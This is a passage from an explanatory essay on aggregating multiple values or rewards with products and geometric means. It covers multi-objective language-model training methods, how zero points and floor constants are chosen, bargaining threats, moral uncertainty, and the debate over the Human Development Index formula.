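At their best, the models trained on sums were nearly as good as the others at 3B and 7B. The main difference is that they deteriorated more as training went on, so a developer who tests the model regularly and keeps the best version would gain much less from changing the rule. Montero and colleagues also chose the settings for the smooth minimum based mainly on final scores at 7B, which favours the smooth minimum in that comparison, although they used the same settings at the other sizes. As in the ProRubric experiment, training on a single overall score from the judge was competitive, and at 7B it had the higher final score, 0.160.

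When models were trained to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format, the choice of rule hardly affected the scores. The smaller model scored 71.9% with both GDPO and the smooth minimum, and the larger one scored 80.7% with GDPO and 80.4% with the smooth minimum. However, the model learned to use the right format sooner with the smooth minimum.

### Changing more than the rule

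*GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, applies Nash welfare to language-model training more directly. The method first removes the correlations between the rewards, so that criteria that measure nearly the same thing don't count twice. It then combines the rewards with a rule such as Nash welfare or a smooth minimum. On mathematics problems, accuracy was on average 1.5% better than with GDPO, and the model used its tokens 1.5 times as efficiently. Because the method changes both the rewards and how they are combined, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from Nash welfare.

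ByteDance uses a product of rewards in a large online shopping system. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a model that chooses which products, videos and advertisements to show a user, and in what order. During training, the model produces 32 lists for each request, and reward models score every list for clicks, orders, sales value and likely repeat purchases. For each objective, the best list gets 1 and the worst gets a tiny positive number. The reward is a weighted geometric mean of these four numbers.

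With equal weights, a list that is best on three objectives and worst on the fourth would score 0.1, while one that is halfway on all four would score 0.5. An ordinary average would rank the first list higher, by 0.75 to 0.5. But these scores are relative to the other lists, so the worst of 32 excellent lists is penalized as heavily as the worst of 32 terrible ones.

The researchers compared the method with GRPO, GDPO and another method called HERO, using the same reward models and the same kind of list generator. The table shows how much each method improved on lists from the company's previous system, as estimated by the reward models.

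| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GRPO | 7.5% | 26.1% | 20.6% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |
| HERO | 7.7% | 24.9% | 13.1% |

The geometric mean did best on orders and sales value, but GDPO improved clicks almost twice as much. Results varied a lot from day to day, with standard deviations for sales value of about 6 percentage points under the geometric mean and 10 under GDPO. The researchers say that the geometric mean doesn't guarantee an improvement on every objective. In a test with real users, the complete system raised sales per user by 2.63%, but it replaced the whole previous system, so the test shows little about the effect of the geometric mean itself.

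### Bargaining over gradients

Nash-MTL, which Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies Nash's bargaining rule to each training step instead of to the scores. Let gᵢ be the gradient of objective i, which is the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises that objective fastest. A small update d raises objective i by about gᵢ · d. Among updates of a given length, Nash-MTL chooses the one that maximizes the product of these gains,

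(g₁ · d) × (g₂ · d) × … × (gₙ · d),

with every gain positive. The disagreement point is making no update at all.

Suppose two objectives have gradients at right angles, and the first gradient is 10 times as long as the second. A step along their sum gives the first objective 99.5% of the largest gain it could get from a step of that length, and the second only 10%. Nash-MTL gives each 71%.

If some small update improves every objective, the Nash-MTL update does too. But the update depends only on the gains from the current step, so an objective scoring 0.01 gets no more protection than one scoring 0.9. Nash-MTL therefore doesn't maximize the Nash welfare of the scores. Its guarantee of improving every objective also depends on accurate gradients, which are hard to estimate from a limited number of replies.

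In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) tested Nash-MTL, eight other existing methods and one of their own. None of the ten maximizes a plain product of rewards. They trained small language models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell.

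The results depended heavily on the model. Of the 19 runs, 18 were on two versions of Qwen2.5. On both versions, every existing method that learned at all, including Nash-MTL, lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy from its peak. On a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B, only the weighted sum showed interference. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment on that model with GRPO, the weighted sum showed no interference either, so changing the training algorithm helped as much as changing the combination rule.

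A Qwen2.5 model trained only for accuracy ended at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards, so the loss wasn't just a sign of unstable training.

Lu and Jiang also prove that, however the rewards are combined, a small enough training step raises an objective's average if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined score, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. A positive covariance means that replies with a higher combined score also tend to do better on that objective.

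Training on a product can also lower one criterion while protecting another. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a reply that scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for brevity and one that scores 0.5 for each. Their geometric means are 0.3 and 0.5, so training favours the second reply, and average accuracy falls from 0.7 towards 0.5. An equally weighted sum gives both replies the same score, which leaves average accuracy at 0.7. Whether the product gives a better result depends on whether brevity was worth protecting.

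## Where should zero be set?

Zero should be the level at which a value counts as completely lost, and at least one available option must keep every value above it. The product protects a value only from reaching that level, and the mathematics doesn't determine where the level is. Moving zero can reverse a choice, and people can exploit most of the usual ways of setting it. Small constants make products easier to work with near zero, but they also weaken the protection.

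### Moving zero changes the choice

The options (1, 9) and (4, 4) have products of 9 and 16, so the second ranks higher. Measuring the first component from a zero point 10 units lower changes the options to (11, 9) and (14, 4). Their products are 99 and 56, so the first now ranks higher. An equally weighted sum ranks the first option higher both times, by 10 to 8 and then by 20 to 18, because the shift raises both totals by the same amount.

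A much smaller shift is enough to reverse the choice. With a shift of c, the products are 9(1 + c) and 4(4 + c), which are equal at c = 1.4. The choice reverses because a product depends on proportional changes. A drop from 4 to 1 removes three quarters of the first component, while a drop from 14 to 11 removes only about a fifth.

The Human Development Index has the same property. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes this index, which combines health, education and income for each country. Each dimension gets a score of

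(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

and the index is the geometric mean of the three scores. As UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* points out, the choice of maximum doesn't affect percentage comparisons between countries, but the choice of minimum does. Changing the maximum multiplies every country's score by the same number, while changing the minimum moves zero.

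The strong guarantee is also measured from the zero point. Suppose two people share 100 points and the product uses each person's gain above their zero point. With both zero points at 0, each person gets 50. If the first person's zero point rises to 80, only 20 points remain to be shared as gains, so the first person gets 90 and the second gets 10. The second person still gets half of the most they could have had, but that maximum has fallen from 100 to 20.

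### Scores below zero

An option with scores of (−3, −4) beats one with scores of (3, 3), because its product is 12 rather than 9. Giving the first option a third score of −5 would make its product −60. Under a plain product, whether failures help or hurt an option therefore depends on whether their number is even or odd.

In the Human Development Index, a country that fell below the minimums for both life expectancy and income would get two negative scores, which would multiply to a positive number. In 2010, UNDP set the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years, while noting that life expectancy had been lower in crises such as the Rwandan genocide.

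Nash's bargaining rule avoids the problem by excluding any deal that leaves someone below zero. This requires at least one deal that leaves nobody below zero, so Garrabrant wants zero to represent a default world that people can achieve, where everyone can have non-negative utility at the same time. If zero is too high, the rule excludes every option and can't identify the least bad one. Small measurement errors can also change the result, since the rule excludes (100, −0.01) but keeps (0.1, 0.1).

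Another solution is to change the rule. Gao and colleagues used a smooth minimum when their scores could be negative. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, kept the product but first passed each gain x through a function that is always positive,

log(1 + e^(5x)) / 5.

A gain of 3 stays almost exactly 3, a gain of 0 becomes 0.14, and a gain of −1 becomes 0.0013. The option (−3, −4) then has a product very close to zero and loses to (3, 3). But well below zero, the logarithm of this function is almost a straight line, so (−3, −1) and (−2, −2) get nearly the same score. In that region, a gain in one component can offset a loss in another just as it does in a sum.

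### Candidates for zero

The table lists seven possible zero points. They protect different things, even when the scores and the formula are the same.

| Zero point | Who uses or suggests it | What the product protects |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point | Nash, for bargaining | Each party's gain over having no deal |
| Status quo | Nash-MTL, for training steps | Each component's improvement on its present level |
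| Worst possible outcome | Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, for moral theories | Each theory's distance from its worst available score |
| Acceptability threshold | UNDP, for countries | Each dimension's margin above a minimum |
| Reference output | Wang and colleagues, for language models | Quality relative to a chosen reply |
| Lowest score in a batch | *OneTrans-GSR*, for lists of products | Standing relative to the other candidates |
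| Boundaries | Garrabrant, as a suggestion | Possibly, what each party has if others leave it alone |

### Fallbacks and threats

The disagreement point, which is what each person gets if there is no agreement, is a natural zero when people can walk away, because nobody has to accept less than that. But a good fallback also gives a party more power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that a party with little to gain from an agreement has a stronger bargaining position.

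Suppose two people share a budget of 1 and have fallbacks of d₁ and d₂. Maximizing the product of their gains gives the first person

(1 + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

Raising your own fallback by 0.2 therefore gets you another 0.1 of the budget. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) mentions this incentive to improve one's own fallback. Lowering the other person's fallback by the same amount gets you the same gain.

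For example, suppose both fallbacks are 0, so each person gets 0.5. The first person then makes a believable threat to start a fight if the two can't agree. A fight would leave the first person with −0.1 and the second with −0.4, so these become the new fallbacks. Maximizing the product now gives the first person 0.65 and the second 0.35. The first person gains from the threat without carrying it out.

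Such threats are possible because one side's actions can affect the other's fallback. *BATNAs in negotiation*, an article on the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", criticizes the common assumption that a fallback is independent of the other side. In many relationships the two sides' fallbacks depend on each other. A designer can refuse to count fallbacks that result from threats, but then has to decide what the fallbacks would have been without the threats.

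When the components are goals of a single system, the designer has to define the disagreement point. Foglia and colleagues did this for a neural network with three parts and three errors to reduce. They first trained each part to reduce only its own error, until no part could improve much through a small change on its own. They set zero at the errors reached at that point, then trained the whole network on the product of the improvements over those errors.

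Their method did better than several others on a test problem about fluid flow. However, the other methods adjust the gradients directly and don't use a disagreement point, so the comparison doesn't show that this zero is better than another. This zero may also favour some parts for no good reason. In the first stage, one part can leave another with a large error, which then becomes the other part's fallback and has the same effect as a threat.

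The status quo is easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues use it as the zero point when merging the specialized subnetworks, or experts, inside a language model. They model the merge as bargaining among the experts over how to change a shared set of parameters, and leaving those parameters unchanged counts as zero. As in Nash-MTL, the product then favours changes that help every expert.

Using the status quo as zero can also preserve an existing inequality. Suppose two people have 9 and 1 points and are about to share 10 more. If zero is the status quo, maximizing the product gives each of them 5 more, for totals of 14 and 6. If zero is having no points and they can share all 20, each gets 10. The richer person can do better still by taking 4 of the new points before the bargaining begins. The status quo is then 13 and 1, and sharing the remaining 6 equally gives totals of 16 and 4.

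### Worst outcomes and minimum standards

For a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider setting each theory's zero at the worst score it gives any available option. This doesn't require imagining what would happen if the theories failed to agree. But adding a terrible option that nobody would choose can change the result.

Suppose two equally weighted theories share a budget of 1, and the worst score under each is 0. Each theory gets 0.5. Adding an option that scores 0 under the first theory and −0.4 under the second lowers the second theory's zero to −0.4, and the best split becomes 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. Somebody who controls the list of options can therefore reduce a theory's share by adding an option that scores below its current worst. Nash's axiom about irrelevant alternatives doesn't prevent this, because it applies only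 when zero stays fixed as the options change.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also mention a version that uses only the options on the frontier, which would exclude the terrible option in this example. They suggest the "random dictator" point as well, which sets zero at the average result of a lottery. The person picks a theory at random, with probabilities equal to their confidence in each, and takes the option that theory ranks highest.

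The choice between these zeros can matter a lot for a theory the person thinks is probably false. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two theories, and the person can choose among them by lottery. If the person is 90% confident in the first theory and zero is each theory's worst score, maximizing the weighted product gives scores of 0.90 and 0.23. If zero is instead the random dictator point, (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 0.95 and 0.11, so the second theory's score falls by about half.

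Setting zero at an acceptability threshold defines more directly what counts as a complete loss. UNDP describes its minimums as subsistence values or "natural" zeros. Its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) still set the minimum for life expectancy at 20 years, because no country had a lower figure in the 20th century. The minimum for schooling is 0 years, because societies can survive without formal education.

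Sometimes the right threshold differs between groups. For its Gender Development Index, UNDP uses minimum life expectancies of 22.5 years for women and 17.5 for men, to allow for women's average biological advantage of five years. With a shared minimum of 20, women would score as better off because of this difference.

People can game a threshold by exaggerating what they need. In the budget example, raising your threshold has the same effect as raising your fallback. If both people claim to need at least 0.6 of the budget, no split is acceptable. Thresholds are therefore safer when someone other than the beneficiaries sets them, using evidence about what happens below them.

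### Zeros taken from a model's outputs

The reference reply that Wang and colleagues use is only partly a zero point, because even a terrible reply has some probability of beating it. A developer who wants to appear to care about harmlessness can choose a harmful reference, which almost any reply will beat. Taking the reference from the starting model's own replies has a similar weakness, because if that model is bad, a reply can beat the reference and still be bad.

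Setting zero at the lowest score in a batch avoids choosing a reference, but it makes zero depend on the other candidates. Suppose three replies score 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90 for safety, and the developer rescales the scores so that the worst reply gets 0 and the best gets 1. They become 0, 0.2 and 1. If a fourth reply scores 0.40, the first three become 0.8, 0.84 and 1. A product would reject the first reply in the batch of three, where its rescaled score is 0, but not necessarily in the batch of four.

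A larger batch is more likely to include a very bad reply, which lowers zero for the whole batch. Even batch size can therefore affect how a particular reply scores under the product.

### Boundaries

Garrabrant suggests that understanding boundaries might help define the default world. *«Boundaries», Part 1* argues that the concept of a boundary is missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory, and starts from the boundaries of living systems. One way to apply the idea is to set zero at what each person has when others stay out of their body, home and property.

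This would deal with some threats. If your neighbour threatens to burn down your house, your zero doesn't fall, because burning the house would cross your boundary. Your neighbour can still refuse to trade with you, but the default already assumes no trade. However, it is hard to agree on where the boundaries are. People who live near a factory may disagree with its owner about whether smoke crosses theirs. When one agent holds several values, it is even less clear what the boundary of each value would be. Garrabrant offers the idea only as a possibility, and it isn't yet a method for calculating a zero point.

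### What a floor constant costs

Even after choosing a zero point, researchers often avoid scores of exactly zero. Fan and colleagues, for example, add a small constant λ to each component before taking logarithms. The option (10, 0) then has a product of λ² + 10λ, and (4, 4) has a product of λ² + 8λ + 16, so (10, 0) scores higher once λ exceeds 8.

With a smaller constant, an option that scores zero on one value can still win, but it needs a higher score on the other. With λ added to both components, (a, 0) beats (4, 4) when a is greater than 8 + 16/λ. Another method is to replace any score below λ with λ. For λ up to 4, the break-even value of a is then 16/λ.

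| Floor constant λ | Break-even a if λ is added | Break-even a if λ is a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 168 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 1,608 | 1,600 |

How safe this is depends on how high the other component can go. If no component can exceed 10, adding any constant below 8 prevents this particular trade. If one of them has no upper limit, a strong enough optimizer can eventually raise it enough to make the trade worthwhile.

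Multiplying out the new product shows what the constant does:

(x₁ + λ)(x₂ + λ) = x₁x₂ + λ(x₁ + x₂) + λ².

The last term is the same for every option, so the agent maximizes the product plus λ times the sum. As λ grows, the sum matters more and the ranking approaches the one an ordinary sum would give.

The constant also has to suit the units of the scores. With λ = 1, (4, 4) beats (10, 0) by 25 to 11. If we divide all the scores by 10 and keep the same constant, (0.4, 0.4) loses to (1, 0) by 1.96 to 2. A plain product would choose the balanced option in both cases.

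UNDP also had to choose such a constant for its 2010 Gender Inequality Index. It counted parliaments with no women as having 0.1% women, partly because a geometric mean doesn't work with zeros and partly because women in those countries still had some political influence. Using 0.01% instead would have lowered the women's score in those countries by 32%.

To measure inequality in schooling, UNDP adds one year to everyone's years of schooling. It then subtracts the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary average from 1. Suppose half of a population has no schooling and the other half has 10 years. Adding one year gives an inequality of 45%, while adding a tenth of a year would give 80%. If nothing were added, inequality would be 100% if even one person had never been to school.

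### When every option scores zero

Leaving out the constant can make it hard for an agent to learn. Suppose a model's replies score (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). All three products are zero, so an algorithm that compares the replies cannot rank them. A sum would score the first two above the third.

The problem gets worse as the number of criteria grows. If a reply has to pass five independent tests and has a 10% chance of passing each, only one reply in 100,000 will pass them all. With eight replies per prompt, a reply would earn a reward above zero about once every 12,500 prompts. On the other prompts, the model would learn nothing about which replies came closest.

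With graded scores, whether raising a single component can lift the product above zero depends on how many components are at zero. The slope of a product with respect to one component is the product of all the others. At (0, 0.5), raising the first component increases the product, so the agent has a direction to follow. At (0, 0), raising either component alone leaves the product at zero. An agent that takes small steps in the steepest direction can therefore get stuck there, with both components as bad as possible.

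Taking logarithms creates the opposite problem. The slope of log x is 1/x, which is 1,000 at x = 0.001, so one neglected component, and any noise in measuring it, can dominate each training step. Adding λ before taking the logarithm limits the slope to 1/λ. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 makes training more stable by lowering this limit from 100 to 1. It also lowers the break-even score in the table from 1,608 to 24, which means a much smaller gain elsewhere can make up for sacrificing a component.

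Using λ as a minimum is worse for learning than adding it. If the minimum is 0.1, improving a component from 0.01 to 0.09 does not change the product. The function that Foglia and colleagues use avoids a completely flat region, but they also add a small constant before taking the logarithm. If this constant were 0.001, the slope would be about 3.6 at the disagreement point, 2.9 one point below it and only 0.05 two points below it. Their second stage starts at the disagreement point, where the slope is still large enough to be useful. An agent that started much lower would have almost no slope to guide its improvement.

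A designer can instead use a sum until every component is above zero and then switch to a product. For pass-or-fail criteria, this resembles the rule of first maximizing the number of non-zero components. The agent can learn from partial success, but while the sum is in use, it still has the same reason to concentrate on the easy criteria.

### The Human Development Index near zero

The Human Development Index is a useful example because its zero points and formula are public. Until 2010, it was the ordinary average of its three scores. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean because critics had objected that a high score in one dimension could fully make up for a low score in another.

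The change made little difference to countries with balanced scores. China scored 0.85 for life expectancy, 0.59 for education and 0.58 for income, so its geometric mean was 0.66 and its ordinary average 0.67. UNDP reported that the geometric mean affected rankings only moderately and changed the index most for countries with uneven development.

UNDP had set the minimum income at the lowest figure on record for any country, rather than at a subsistence level. That figure was $163 per person per year, Zimbabwe's income in 2008. In the 2010 report, Zimbabwe's income was about $176, so its income score was only about 0.01. Its overall index was 0.14, the lowest in the world.

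In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, the economist Martin Ravallion calculated what Zimbabwe would have needed to catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had the next-lowest index, 0.24. It could have done so with a life expectancy of 154 years instead of 47, a combined measure of schooling of 41 years instead of 8.2, or an income of $240.

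Judged by the index, economic growth therefore seemed to be almost the only thing worth pursuing. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated that the extra annual income needed to offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the index was $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

The formula shows where these numbers come from. If L is life expectancy and Y is income, the income needed to make up for a small loss of life expectancy is, per year,

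Y × log(Y/163) / (L − 20).

Income appears as a logarithm because UNDP assumes that each extra dollar does less for people than the one before. As income approaches $163, the income term approaches zero, and so does the value of a year of life. For Zimbabwe, the formula gives a value of about $0.50 for a year of life.

The next table shows the same calculation for three rules and two minimum incomes, with everything else unchanged. The middle row uses a power mean with p = ½.

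| Rule | Minimum of $163 | Minimum of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $18 | $19 |
| Power mean, p = ½ | $3.00 | $8.50 |
| Geometric mean | $0.50 | $3.70 |

Both the rule and the zero point matter. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean had caused the large fall in the value of life expectancy, and that changing the minimums and maximums alone had not. But he also thought the minimum income was arguably too high, and that different limits would have reduced the effect of the switch. With a minimum income of $100, the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe under the geometric mean would have been about seven times as high, and the country's overall index would have been about 0.26 instead of 0.14.

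UNDP lowered the minimum to $100 in its next report. According to UNDP notes reproduced by the education company BYJU'S (2018), it did so because official data for very poor economies miss a lot of subsistence farming and other work outside the market. If so, Zimbabwe was never as close to a real zero as the 2010 index implied, and the geometric mean gave a huge weight to raising recorded income because the minimum was set too high.

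Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, defended the index on behalf of UNDP's report office. He argued that it measures what people are able to do and be (their capabilities), and that its trade-offs don't put a price on life. In his view, the large differences between countries only show that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. A longer version of the reply, reposted on the website PelicanWeb, attributes the trade-offs to imperfect substitution, under which a country that is doing much worse in one dimension should care more about improving that one.

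Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that UNDP couldn't dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant, since it had changed the formula in order to change them. He agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation, but thought an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty could fix this with less extreme results. Chakravarty's index raises each score to a power below 1 and averages the results, so it ranks countries the same way as a power mean with p between 0 and 1.

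This alternative seems reasonable when the minimum is uncertain, because a score near zero then has less influence over everything else. But it lets a large enough gain in another value make up for the complete loss of one. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* also found that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs but the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings.

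UNDP still multiplies the three main scores, but within education it has gone back to addition. In 2010 it took the geometric mean of adults' average schooling and children's expected schooling, but by 2025 it was using the ordinary average. It wanted progress among children to make up fully for low schooling among adults, because many developing countries have adults with little education but are trying hard to get every child into school.

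## Do scaling, weighting and the list of values still matter?

Multiplying a component by a positive constant never changes which option has the largest product, so nobody has to agree on units before combining the scores. The shape of each scale, the exponents and the list of values still matter. The drawback of ignoring units is that a product treats a trivial preference and a vital one alike.

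### Why units drop out

Multiply each component xᵢ by a positive constant cᵢ. The weighted product becomes

(c₁x₁)^w₁ × … × (cₙxₙ)^wₙ = (c₁^w₁ × … × cₙ^wₙ) × (x₁^w₁ × … × xₙ^wₙ).

The first bracket on the right is the same positive number for every option, so the order of the options stays the same.

With a product, a designer can therefore measure income in dollars or in cents without changing how the options rank. In a weighted sum, switching to cents makes income count 100 times as much unless the designer also adjusts its weight. This is why a higher value for swords changed what Fan and colleagues' weighted-sum agent collected, but hardly affected the agent that maximized Nash welfare.

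The invariance can also be a reason to choose the product. *Scrambled Multiply-with-Carry Pseudorandom Number Generators* (2026) rates random number generators by their quality in several dimensions, and treats a 10% advantage in one as comparable to a 10% advantage in another. A classical result from social choice theory implies that such requirements essentially force the use of a weighted geometric mean, though they don't determine the weights.

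### Bending a scale

Rescaling a score can change which reply has the highest product, unless it only multiplies the score by a positive constant. Suppose one reply exactly meets its targets for two properties, and another misses the first target by 1 point and exceeds the second target by 3. If the sigmoid function σ converts these margins to scores between 0 and 1, the products are 0.25 for the first reply and 0.256 for the second, so the second wins. If the sigmoid is twice as steep, with σ(2z) as the score for a margin of z, the products are 0.25 and 0.12, so the first wins.

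Taking the logarithm of a component can make its unit matter again. Suppose option A gives an income of $10 and a health score of 6, and option B gives $100 and a health score of 4. With base-10 logarithms of income in dollars, the products are 1 × 6 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so B wins. With income in cents, they are 3 × 6 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16, so A wins. The ranking changes because multiplying income by 100 adds 2 to its logarithm, which moves the zero point.

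### Exponents are weights

Squaring a component has the same effect as doubling its exponent, and somebody has to choose the exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a person's confidence in each moral theory as the exponents, but the relative importance of accuracy and brevity has no such obvious source. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, compare systems for searching financial documents with a weighted geometric mean, because the ranking doesn't depend on how they scale the criteria. They still had to set the exponents (0.2, 0.3 and 0.5) by hand.

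Sometimes the exponents hardly matter. For the random number generators, equal exponents would have changed only one of the selected designs, and the five best candidates in each search had weighted geometric means within 1.3% of one another. The exponents matter much more when a budget is divided among values with constant returns. Each value's share then equals its exponent, so raising an exponent from ½ to ⅔ shifts a sixth of the budget to that value.

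### Entering a value twice

Suppose two values share a budget of 1, and the first gets b. With equal exponents, the product b × (1 − b) is largest at b = ½. If the designer lists the first value twice, the product becomes b × b × (1 − b). Its slope, 2b − 3b², is zero at b = ⅔, so the first value gets two thirds of the budget. With k copies, it gets k/(k + 1).

Kalai (1977) proved in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* that, for two people, the weighted versions of Nash's rule are exactly those that arise from replicating the parties in the unweighted version. A designer who lists values without weights therefore still sets weights by how many times each value appears in the list.

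Listing a value more than once affects sums too, but less predictably. If one value gains 10 points per unit of budget and another gains 1, maximizing the sum puts the whole budget into the first. That doesn't change if the second value is listed up to nine times, but if it is listed eleven times, it gets the whole budget.

Under Nash's rule, a party can often exploit this by pretending to be two agents, according to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible gain. Under that rule, each side still gets half if the two agents both count the same money. But if each agent counts only the money it receives, all three agents get a third, so the party posing as two gets two thirds.

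A designer who doesn't want duplicate values to count extra can split one exponent between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that x^α × x^β = x^(α+β), so it makes no difference whether a person has 50% confidence in one theory or 25% in each of two identical copies.

### Criteria that overlap

Duplicates also appear by accident. *ARCO* (2026) gives examples of automatically written rubrics in which all seven criteria were identical or reworded the same requirement.

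In a product of pass-or-fail criteria, an exact copy of a criterion does no harm if the judge gives it the same verdict as the original, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. Reworded copies can make a good reply fail if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good reply on each wording, independently of the others. With seven wordings, the reply passes them all only 48% of the time.

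*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) deletes criteria whose text exactly matches an earlier one. It doesn't ask a language model to merge similar criteria, partly because the model's judgments about redundancy could be biased. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking whether removing a criterion would change only how many points each requirement gets. Related criteria aren't necessarily redundant by this test. For example, a file can be valid JSON, a common data format, without containing the required fields.

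Overlap is usually a matter of degree, so another approach is to let similar items share weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) proposed this for uses such as weighting the tasks in a benchmark. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extended the idea to any measure of distance between items. Its method links items that are closer than a distance threshold and groups those with the same links. In the simplest version, every group gets equal weight, which its members share. The method repeats this at many thresholds and averages the weights over all of them.

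If two criteria are 0.1 apart, a third is more than 1 away from both, and the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 1, the similar pair gets 52% of the total weight. With equal weights, the pair would get 67%. Berriaud and colleagues prove that adding near-copies of an item can increase its influence only by a limited amount, however many are added. But someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between two values.

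Researchers also correct for correlation between the scores. One method, whitening, combines several scores into new ones that are uncorrelated and equally spread out. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to weight criteria when a judge model chooses the better of two replies. With GPT-4o as the judge, replacing equal weights with whitened ones raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on 350 difficult pairs, and from 71.2% to 73.7% on about 10,200 human preferences. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) applies whitening during training, but describes it as a practical way to reduce redundancy, with no guarantee of removing it.

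Whitening can backfire badly when two rewards are almost identical. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that with weights a and b, where a is larger, it gives the second reward a negative weight if their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²).

They trained a small model on mathematics problems with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, which makes this threshold 0.55. A reply could earn the format reward only if its answer was correct, so the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98 early in training. At that correlation, whitening turns the weights into 2.94 and −2.01. During training, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising.

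In other runs, where the model learned to call software tools, whitening three or four rewards raised the reward during training but didn't improve accuracy on new examples. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicate rewards or leaving them unwhitened.

These experiments all added the scores, whereas GEOMA removes correlations and then applies Nash welfare, which is a product. Using whitened weights as exponents would make a sign reversal more dangerous, because the product grows without limit as a component with a negative exponent approaches zero.

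### Trivial and vital preferences

Scale invariance means that multiplying one person's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change how the product ranks the options. This is useful if the larger numbers only reflect a different unit, but not if that person really has 1,000 times as much at stake.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who is 60% confident that eating meat is fine and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person only slightly prefers the taste of meat, so it might well be right to avoid eating meat. Suppose the only options are to eat meat, not to eat it, or to choose between the two by lottery, and zero is the worst score under each view. If p is the probability of eating meat, the weighted product is p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, which is largest at p = 0.6. The answer would be the same if eating meat were only slightly rude under the second view.

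The same indifference to scale can keep an unlikely view from dominating a person's choices. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive. If she maximizes a weighted sum in which every animal's suffering counts equally, she may spend nearly all her time and money on insects. If she maximizes a product instead, with constant returns and each view's zero set at its worst score, a view she holds with 1% confidence gets 1% of her budget however many insects there are. But a different zero point can give an unlikely view much more influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt that a decision rule ought to avoid conclusions like spending nearly everything on insects.

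### Dividing a pie

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. One is risk-neutral and has a utility of x for a share x. The other is risk-averse and has a utility of √y for a share y, so this person values a guaranteed quarter of the pie as much as a 50% chance of getting all of it.

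Nash's rule maximizes x × √(1 − x). The same x maximizes the square of this expression, x² × (1 − x), which is the formula for the budget with one value listed twice. The risk-neutral person therefore gets two thirds of the pie, as if they had entered the negotiation twice, and the risk-averse person gets one third.

It seems unfair to give someone less because they are more afraid of ending up with nothing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the risk-averse person 38%, slightly more than the product does. Adding the utilities gives them only a quarter, even though both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1, because the sum x + √(1 − x) is largest when the other person's share, x, is three quarters.

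The unfairness comes from measuring utility by gambles, because the second person's utility then isn't proportional to their share of the pie. A designer who cares about how much pie people get, not about their attitudes to risk, can use the shares themselves as the scores. Maximizing the product then gives each person half.

### Normalizing first, then adding

Like taking a product, normalizing rewards before adding them avoids comparing units. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) normalizes each reward by its average and standard deviation within a group of replies, much as GDPO does. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes its average and standard deviation by the same factor, so the normalized score stays the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the normalized score either, so this method needs no zero point.

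If n rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√n with the total. In a plain sum, the reward that varies most has the most influence.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method by training models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The table shows the results for a small Llama model. The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to those of the untrained model.

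| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
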